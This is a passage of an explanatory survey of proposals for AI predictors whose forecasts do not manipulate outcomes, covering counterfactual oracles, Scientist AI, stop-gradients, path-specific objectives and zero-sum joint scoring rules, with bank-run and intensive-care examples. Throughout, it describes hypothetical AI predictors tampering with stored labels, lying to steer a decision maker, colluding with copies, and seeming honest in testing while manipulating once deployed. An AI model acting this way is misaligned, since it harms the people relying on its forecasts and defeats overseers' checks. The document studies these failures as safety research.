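- It might try to match the label by changing the label.

All three goals lead to the same answers until the optimiser finds an opportunity to tamper, so nobody can tell from its scores which goal it has. Dai concluded that training would have to produce "a rather unnatural kind of agent" that tries to match the label while pretending it has no influence on the label.

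The random draw gives some protection because it happens after the oracle answers. If the oracle writes an exploit into its answer, a person will usually read it, and computer code in place of a probability would look suspicious. Limiting the answer to a single number would leave even less room for an exploit, but would not stop a system that could influence the label in some other way.

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Hubinger doubted that a trained model would adopt a goal about the memory location that stores its loss, because that goal requires a detailed model of the computer. He compared it to a goal about DNA. Evolution selected animals for spreading their DNA, but animals care about things like pain, which they can feel without knowing any genetics. Hubinger made an exception for deceptive models, which might tamper with the loss to protect some other goal.

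Dai's reply, that further training might favour the goal about memory, is stronger if the labels contain mistakes. If 1% of the stored labels are wrong, a model that aims at the truth will lose points on those questions, while a model that aims to match the stored labels can learn to predict the mistakes. Hubinger's argument also becomes weaker as models learn more about computers for other reasons, because they may already have the detailed knowledge that the goal requires. He may well be right about simple systems, but his argument is a poor reason to trust a very capable one.

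### Questions about a world without the AI

Another proposal changes the question instead of the scoring. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes considers a system that has learned to fill in the hidden parts of files. If it then interacts with people and includes these interactions in its model of the world, it may begin to give manipulative answers. Byrnes was unsure what it would steer towards, but his best guess was that it would favour answers that lead to typical replies, because the low probability of an unusual reply might wrongly lower the probability of the answer before it.

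Byrnes wanted a system that never considers the effects of its own output. He proposed asking, for example, how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. The system's answer doesn't affect that imagined world, so the system can answer well without considering how its answer affects readers. People should also be able to understand the imagined cure, since a person would have found it.

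Nobody can observe the world without AI, however, so the designer has no outcome to score the answer against. The counterfactual oracle can be scored because its answers really do go unread 2% of the time. Byrnes's proposal instead relies on a predictor that learned from other questions and takes this one literally. A system that had already learned to choose answers for their effects could do so here too, because the question's wording wouldn't remove that goal.

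### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which is built around a predictor with no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for training the predictor. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the team, which includes researchers from the nonprofit LawZero.

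Bengio and colleagues' predictor learns from a fixed set of records to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given those records and a broad set of starting beliefs. Most text is recorded as something somebody said, not as a fact. If a blogger writes that a bank is failing, the predictor is given only the fact that the blogger wrote it, and has to estimate whether the bank is failing. They intend this to stop the predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions of the people it reads.

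Their main rule, which they call consequence-invariant training, forbids any training signal that rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. The rule covers the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model. A developer who released several versions and kept the one with the most accurate forecasts would break it, because that version might have been accurate because it made its forecasts come true. The rule therefore excludes the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues found could teach learners to sacrifice present performance.

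The predictor may still reason about the effects of its answers. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, meaning a change made from outside, as in an experiment. It can estimate the chance of a petrol shortage if the town publishes a forecast of 90%. But the predictor may not receive any learning signal from the effects of the published forecast, so the rule works like a stop-gradient. Developers who later observe those effects may add them to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

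A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a forecast q that the predictor would still give if the scaffold released q. In the experiment with fictional companies, the counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6, and the company earns 7.8 after that forecast is released. The scaffold would solve q = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6q and release a forecast of 10.5. That forecast would come true, but it would raise the company's profit by more than the oracle's forecast does.

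Several forecasts may pass this test, as 10%, 60% and 90% all do in the bank-run example. The scaffold then chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect, and could pick 10% because it is the safest. If no forecast passes, it can release the one that comes closest. Scientist AI as a whole therefore takes the effects of its answers into account. The design is meant to keep the predictor from having a hidden preference about those effects, and to leave any choice between outcomes to the scaffold's written rules.

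The scaffold can also withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar check on an AI agent's proposal to install a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch would do, and another part of the system compares the estimates with preset limits. All such checks depend on the predictor giving honest estimates of harm.

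Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To calculate R, they group all possible predictors by loss and find the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is small because a serious plot would need many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards the plot's results.

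Nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the paper reports no experiments. It also leaves questions open, including how multiple such predictors would affect one another and whether a predictor could hold beliefs it cannot express in words. The predictor could still contain an inner optimiser, but Bengio and colleagues argue that the optimiser would have to either reveal itself in the predictor's written explanations or keep up a rare pattern of errors.

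The bound is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single forecast may start a bank run without either, because a 90% forecast of a run becomes accurate once depositors read it. In that case, safety depends on whether the training rule leaves the predictor indifferent to the run and whether the scaffold's written rules select the 10% forecast.

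## Objectives that ignore the effect of the answer

A short calculation shows what training must leave out if a predictor is to be indifferent to a bank run. If f(p) is again the true probability of a run after the predictor announces p, the slope of its expected quadratic score S(p, f(p)) is

dS/dp = 4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p).

The term 4(f(p) − p) is the gain from matching the outcome, and it pushes the forecast towards the true probability. The term (4p − 2)f′(p) is the gain from changing the outcome. When readers follow the forecast, this second term pushes it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. In the bank-run example, a forecast of 70% makes the true probability 71.8%, so the first term is about 0.07 and the second about 0.90. Training on the full slope would therefore raise the forecast mainly because a higher forecast makes the run more predictable.

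A stop-gradient deletes the part of the gradient that comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome. The rest is zero only when p = f(p), where p is the forecast and f(p) is the outcome's probability after people have read it, so training can settle only on a forecast that is still accurate once read. Treutlein and Hudson presented this idea in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved it for any number of outcomes, provided the scoring rule is smooth and penalises every small error.

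### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the outcome it produces. In symbols, p* is stable if

p* = argmax_p S(p, f(p*)).

A forecast p* is performatively stable if it maximises S(p, f(p*)) over p, with the outcome held fixed at f(p*). A performatively optimal forecast maximises S(p, f(p)), where the outcome changes with the forecast. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f.

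In the bank example, a forecast of 90% is stable. If the chance of a run stayed at 90%, announcing 100% would lower the expected score from 0.82 to 0.80. But 90% is not optimal, because announcing 100% makes a run more likely and raises the expected score to 0.892.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the difference as a game. One player chooses the forecast p and tries to match a probability q, while the other chooses q and tries to match f(p). If they choose at the same time, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and the other player adapts, the forecaster does best by choosing the optimal forecast, just as a driver in the game of chicken does well by being known to go straight.

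Ordinary gradient training has the stop-gradient built in, so it ignores how the announcement affects the outcome, but other training methods take that effect into account. Suppose a designer has the forecaster try many announcements and record the average score for each. The average is highest for 100%, so the forecaster learns to announce 100%. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE also optimise S(p, f(p)), as do methods that estimate how the outcome responds to the announcement. All of these methods can score one question at a time, so they don't need a longer horizon.

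### Retraining the bank-run forecaster

A developer can reach a stable forecast by retraining the forecaster repeatedly. In the simplest version, each new forecaster announces the probability that resulted from the previous forecast, so pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ). The table shows two forecasters in the bank-run example that differ only in their initial forecasts.

| Rounds of retraining | Forecast starting at 50% | Forecast starting at 70% |
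| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 9 | 13.5% | 87.0% |
| 12 | 10.3% | 89.1% |

The slope of f explains where they end up. Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by the slope. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so the distance shrinks there. At 60% it is 1.225, so the distance grows. A forecaster that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Gradient training in small steps leads to the same two fixed points, because the matching term always points from p towards f(p).

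The forecaster that ends at 90% has gained nothing from making the run more likely, and its forecast is accurate, but the bank will probably still fail. The forecast that depositors get depends on the starting point, which a developer may have chosen for unrelated reasons. For example, a forecaster that first learned from the records of a banking crisis might well start above 60%.

Oesterheld and colleagues still think such a forecaster would probably be safer than one that optimises its influence, because it reports its true beliefs and does not select the most predictable fixed point. Users could also try to consult it only when there is only one fixed point and it is safe.

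Limiting the audience is one way to arrange this. Suppose only half the depositors see the forecast, and assume for simplicity that the chance of a run is then halfway between f(p) and 10%. The slope is now below 1 everywhere, so there is only one fixed point, at 10%. A forecaster that starts at 90% drops to 50% after one round, 29% after two and 17% after three. The stop-gradient is the same in both cases, and the forecast becomes safe because it has less influence.

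### Forecasts that never settle

With a stop-gradient, training can stop only at a fixed point, but it may never stop. Demski pointed out in 2019 that most learning algorithms do not choose between fixed points at all, and that their forecasts may cycle or wander indefinitely. He compared this to fashion, where popularity can lock a trend in, as it did with neckties in business, or end it.

He contrasted ordinary learners with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Logical induction searches exhaustively for fixed points, so a designer can pick the best one by some criterion. The search requires far too much computation for practical use.

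*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, gives an example in which no forecast is accurate after a hospital acts on it. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get extra care and 20% die. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so they get no extra care and 90% die. Full retraining repeats this cycle indefinitely.

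With small training steps, the forecast hovers around 70% instead. Below the threshold it rises in proportion to 90 − 70 = 20, and above the threshold it falls in proportion to 70 − 20 = 50. It therefore spends about five sevenths of its time below the threshold, and the average death rate is about 70%. A hospital that compared only the average forecast with the average death rate would find that they agreed very closely, although most of these patients missed care that would have saved them.

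A forecaster that optimised its score would be even worse for the patients. It would announce exactly 70%, because that is the highest forecast that does not trigger extra care. Its expected quadratic score would be 0.74, and 90% of the patients would die. So in this example the stop-gradient saves lives, although its forecast is not accurate.

### Objectives over the answer alone

A stop-gradient constrains training. Hubinger wanted the same restriction in the trained model's goal, and in 2019 he distinguished goals about the state of the world, the agent's own experience, and the agent's output. He thought a goal about the world turns into full agency too easily, and that a goal about experience might lead the agent to gather resources and run simulations of itself that have the desired experience. He preferred a goal about the output alone, which disregards whatever the output causes.

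One commenter added that "output" should mean the answer as the program defines it mathematically, not the physical record of it. The contents of a memory chip are part of the world, and an agent could protect or alter them. The commenter compared an agent with this goal to someone facing Newcomb's problem who wants to be a person who leaves the second box, whether or not that makes them rich.

Demski objected that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs. For the bank-run forecaster, we can calculate the expected score of each possible announcement after depositors have reacted to it. Maximising that score is then a goal defined only over announcements, but an agent that pursues it announces 100% and probably causes the run.

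Hubinger had considered requiring the goal to be a simple function of the output, but decided that he instead wanted a function that "doesn't go through the consequences" of the output. This answers Demski, but it restricts how the goal was calculated rather than the goal itself. The list above fails this test because its author used f(p) to fill it in. A list that scores each announcement against a fixed 10% chance of a run would pass. An overseer inspecting a trained model would therefore have to find out how the model calculates the values of its answers, since the values alone do not show whether the calculation used consequences.

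Hubinger acknowledged that self-fulfilling forecasts were still possible under such a goal, but he was not very concerned about them as long as no deceptive model was choosing between them. That seems too relaxed for a bank, where an arbitrary choice of forecast can do as much harm as a malicious one. It is reasonable if the main fear is a predictor that plans against its users.

### A predictor without a model of itself

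Another proposal is to keep the predictor unaware of its own role. In October 2019, John Maxwell argued that machine learning systems normally have no special awareness of themselves. A predictor's model of the world might include a machine that makes forecasts, but the predictor would model that machine like anything else and would not identify it as "me". Maxwell argued that it could not choose a forecast based on its effects, because it does not have the answer while it is still computing it.

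Hubinger doubted that this ignorance would last. A predictor that learns about itself from its data would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its forecasts and once in its model of the world. He argued that because training favours simpler models, it should merge the two copies, and the predictor would then recognise itself. Maxwell, who like Hubinger cited no experiment, replied that training data are not usually about the model being trained. He added that a model could be good at predicting a machine like itself without knowing that it is that machine.

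Self-fulfilling forecasts can return even if Maxwell was right about self-awareness. A commenter imagined a predictor with the crude belief that "the metal box on the desk" always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The box is in fact the predictor itself. Somebody asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on the box's forecast. The predictor works out that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling figure, since a worried owner will print everything and buy paperclips. If the box gives that figure, it will be correct, so the predictor gives it, which makes its belief about the box true.

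In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell himself described further ways this could happen:

- The predictor may believe that some forecasting machine is always right. If it revises its story of the future until all the parts agree, it will adjust that machine's forecast to fit the events and the events to fit the forecast, until it reaches a fixed point.
- The predictor may simulate a forecaster that simulates another forecaster, and so on. If the innermost simulation crashes, the next one out predicts a world without its forecast, the one after that predicts a world with the resulting forecast, and each layer applies f once more. Twelve layers would do the work of twelve rounds of retraining.
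- Users may ask the same question again and again, with the predictor taking account of how people reacted to its last answer. Two predictors that learn of each other's forecasts could reach a fixed point in the same way.

Maxwell conceded in the comments that revision would not always end at a fixed point, since improving one part of a story can make another part worse. But he expected good search methods to tend towards fixed points, because a story in which a supposedly reliable forecast fails looks implausible and the search discards it.

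Another commenter described a learner that needs no beliefs about forecasters. It announces A or B at random, in proportion to how often it has seen each happen, and assumes that its announcements have no effect. But B always follows an announcement of B, while A follows an announcement of A only 99% of the time. If the learner announces each half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time. If it then matches that frequency and repeats the process, it will announce A only about 18% of the time after 100 rounds, and eventually it will always announce B. The learner therefore settles on the more reliably self-fulfilling forecast, although it has no representation of its own influence.

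Maxwell suggested asking the predictor what would happen if people ignored its answer and those of any other highly accurate forecaster, then asking separately what a particular action would lead to. Like Byrnes's question about a world without AI, this relies on the predictor taking the condition literally.

### Cutting a route in a causal diagram

Causal diagrams can show more exactly which influence a predictor should ignore. A diagram of the bank-run example has four points: the forecast, the depositors' behaviour, the run and the score. One arrow goes straight from the forecast to the score, because the score measures how closely the forecast matches the outcome. A longer route goes from the forecast to the depositors' behaviour, then to the run, and then to the score.

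Tom Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to find what an agent has a reason to influence. An agent can have a control incentive over something only if a path leads from its decision through that thing to its score. The bank-run forecaster can therefore have a control incentive over the depositors and the run. A rain forecaster has no such incentive over the rain, because no arrow leads from the forecast to the rain. The test does not depend on how many questions count towards the score, so a shorter horizon does not remove the bank-run forecaster's incentive.

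Sebastian Farquhar, who later led the MONA work, proposed path-specific objectives with Ryan Carey and Everitt. The designer marks a delicate part of the world that the agent should not use as a means, and trains the agent only on effects that do not pass through it. If b is the depositors' behaviour, the forecaster would maximise

E[S(p, outcome when b = b₀)],

where b₀ is some baseline behaviour that does not depend on p. This removes the second route, and the scoring rule again rewards honesty about the outcome under b₀.

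The forecast now depends on the choice of b₀. If b₀ is what depositors do when nobody publishes a forecast, the objective is the same as the counterfactual oracle's. If b₀ is how they reacted to last week's forecast of 90%, the forecaster announces 90% again. If the designer updates b₀ after every forecast, the result is the repeated retraining described above.

The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened under b₀, because the observed outcome includes the depositors' actual reaction. And although the method removes the forecaster's incentive to influence depositors, the forecast may still frighten them by accident.

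### Rival forecasters with a fixed total score

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) lets forecasts influence the outcome but sets the scores so that no forecaster can gain from that influence. The decision maker asks for conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each available action. This handles a forecast's effect on the outcome as long as that effect comes through the choice of action.

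A single forecaster then has a new reason to lie. In the intensive care example, an honest forecaster reports a 20% chance of death with extra care and 90% without. The hospital provides the care, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.68. If it falsely reports 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, nobody tests the false figure, and its accurate forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.82. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove a single forecaster's incentive to lie. A rule that favoured good outcomes could remove it, but the designer would have to specify which outcomes are good.

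Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. For each action, the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. The table shows the results for the intensive care example when both forecasters are accurate, unless stated otherwise.

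| False report | Hospital's choice | Payment to A | Payment to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| B reports 95% deaths with care | Extra care | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| B reports 5% deaths without care | No extra care | 1.445 | −1.445 |
| Both report 95% deaths with care | No extra care | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the forecasters steer the hospital but earn nothing from it, because the predictable outcome helps both equally. Either could earn 1.125 by switching to an honest report, since the hospital would then see the favourable forecast and provide the care.

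Hudson proves that this works in general when all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they also knew those probabilities, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only rules of this zero-sum form can give this guarantee, so developers should not expect the right incentives to arise by accident.

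Forecasts for rejected actions may still be false, but not wildly so, because if one forecaster badly misdescribed an action, a rival could profit by getting the decision maker to choose it. The decision maker can enforce honesty about more actions by sometimes choosing at random among those they find acceptable, so they never have to risk a catastrophic one.

The actions also need to be specific. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasters can still influence the choice of dish. More detail makes the list of actions longer, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

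For a bank-run forecast, the editor could treat each number the paper might print as a separate action. The forecasters would privately report how likely a run would be after each number was printed, and the editor could print 10% because it is both accurate and comparatively safe. If the paper published all the conditional forecasts, depositors would react to those too, so the protection would be incomplete.

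### Testing the competition

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A fixed, randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker mostly chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson included the forecast's effect on that choice in the training gradient to make manipulation easy to learn.

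Without the zero-sum rule, the model's forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate because it steered the decision maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Its forecasts across all actions first improved and then became much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the rule, forecasts became more accurate both for the chosen actions and across all actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

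Training did not need a second full model. One version trained the model against a frozen copy of itself. Another used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with an alternative that *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*, a summary of the project, describes as a stop-gradient on the choice of action. The frozen copy gave almost the same results as the stop-gradient, while the dropout version removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that small disagreements between the forecasters help because the more accurate one gains when the decision maker picks the action they disagree about.

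The similarity between the frozen copy and the stop-gradient follows from the payment rule. If πₐ is the chance that the decision maker takes action a, the forecaster's expected payment is

Σₐ πₐ × (own score on a − copy's score on a).

Changing the report can alter πₐ, but the two scores are equal for every action, so this shift doesn't affect the predictor's reward. The predictor is rewarded only for accuracy. Competition against an exact copy is therefore another way to implement a stop-gradient.

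These toy experiments show that the rule can remove learned manipulation as well as prevent it, at least when the manipulation came from the slope that the rule cancels. Hudson calls for tests in more complex settings with real data.

### Collusion and unequal knowledge

A group that includes every forecaster cannot increase its total score by lying, because the total is always zero. Smaller coalitions can even help when the decision maker averages the forecasts of three or more forecasters. One honest forecaster may then be unable to correct the others' pessimism about the best action, but Hudson notes that a coalition of honest forecasters could correct it and would score higher by doing so.

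Forecasters could still collude for some reason other than the score. Two that both wanted the hospital to withhold care could submit the same lie and lose nothing, because matching reports pay zero. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such a goal. Even without one, copies that reason superrationally would expect their answers to match, so they would expect to earn zero whether or not they were honest. Zero-sum payments therefore work only on forecasters that treat their rival's report as fixed, which is the same assumption that myopic instances must make about one another.

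According to a comment in the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, the forecasters should probably be separate from any model that analyses their forecasts, so that one objective does not contaminate the other.

Unequal knowledge creates an incentive to steer the decision, even between rivals who would otherwise report honestly. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two treatments, and forecasters A and B both know that treatment X has a 20% death rate. A also knows that treatment Y has a 22% death rate, but B believes it is 30%. If both report their beliefs, the hospital chooses X and each scores 0. If A instead reports 19% for Y, the hospital chooses Y. A loses 0.0018 for its own error but gains 0.0128 from B's larger one, for a net gain of 0.011, and the patients get the slightly worse treatment.

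A gains from lying only because the treatments are nearly equal. If Y had a death rate of 40% and B believed it was 48%, A would have to understate the rate by more than 20 points to get Y chosen, and would lose more than it gained. Hudson lists the assumption that the forecasters have equal knowledge as the main theoretical gap. He considers it less worrying when both are versions of one model, but that makes collusion easier.

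### Prediction markets

Forecasters also compete in a model of prediction markets that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse. Many traders submit forecasts, and the market publishes an average weighted by their capital. A trader with a small share of the capital barely moves the average, so nearly all of its score depends on accuracy. In the bank-run example, a trader with 1% of the capital would misreport by at most about 0.6 percentage points under the quadratic score.

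If every trader is small, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point. One very large trader can distort it, and the small traders' own forecasts are then more accurate than the published average. Without large traders, the forecasters have no power to steer the outcome, but the market also has no tendency to settle on 10% rather than 90%. Chance or history determines which accurate forecast it reaches.

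### What a constraint against manipulation must specify

A non-manipulation constraint requires that a predictor gain nothing, in training or in its own reasoning, from the effect of its answer on the outcome. A developer can implement this only after someone specifies which routes from the answer to the score the constraint excludes. Joint scoring covers the forecasts' effect on the decision maker's choice of action, but not their effect on a crowd that reads them. A rule that covers readers but not the stored record of the outcome still gives the predictor a reason to tamper with that record.

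An objective that excludes a route by which the forecast affects the outcome still has to score the forecast against something. The methods differ in what they use, and this determines which forecast people receive.

| Method | What the forecast is compared with | What decides between several accurate forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop-gradient | The outcome after people have read it, held fixed | The starting point of training |
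| Counterfactual oracle | The outcome when nobody reads it | Nothing, and the forecast may be wrong for its readers |
| Path-specific objective | The outcome under a baseline behaviour | The designer's choice of baseline |
| Joint scoring | The outcome of the chosen action, relative to a rival's forecast | The decision maker's preferences |

The last column matters most for the bank. The constraint requires the predictor to be indifferent between 10% and 90%, so the predictor cannot also choose between them. A person or a written rule has to make that choice, as in Scientist AI. If the starting point determines the answer instead, the choice is still made but is hidden.

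The constraint must also cover the choice between trained models, as Bengio and colleagues' rule does. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a search over training settings could undo a stop-gradient if it kept the settings with the highest total score, because it would favour learners that optimise S(p, f(p)) directly. Selection can reward steering even when every forecaster is honest. If the upper fixed point in the bank example were 95% instead of 90%, the forecaster there would score 0.905 and the one at 10% would score 0.82. A company that kept the best scorer would then select the forecaster that causes the run.

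Regret is a better measure for this purpose. It is the difference between a forecaster's score and the best expected score anyone could have earned on the same outcomes. The forecaster that announces 100% scores 0.892, but someone else who announced the true 94.6% would have scored 0.898, so the forecaster's regret is 0.006. Honest forecasts of 10%, 90% or 95% all have zero regret. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that a forecaster's average regret goes to zero in the long run if and only if its average error does.

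Selecting by regret would therefore reward accuracy regardless of how predictable the outcome became. But the company would need to estimate the true probabilities, which requires many similar cases. It also couldn't compare each forecaster with perfect hindsight, because under a symmetric rule such as the quadratic score, that would rank forecasters by raw score again.

None of these training rules guarantees that the trained model will ignore the effect of its answer. Hudson notes that a model may learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score even if no gradient ever passed through the outcome during training. Such a model would look honest when tested on old records, and would announce 100% only once depositors began to read its forecasts.
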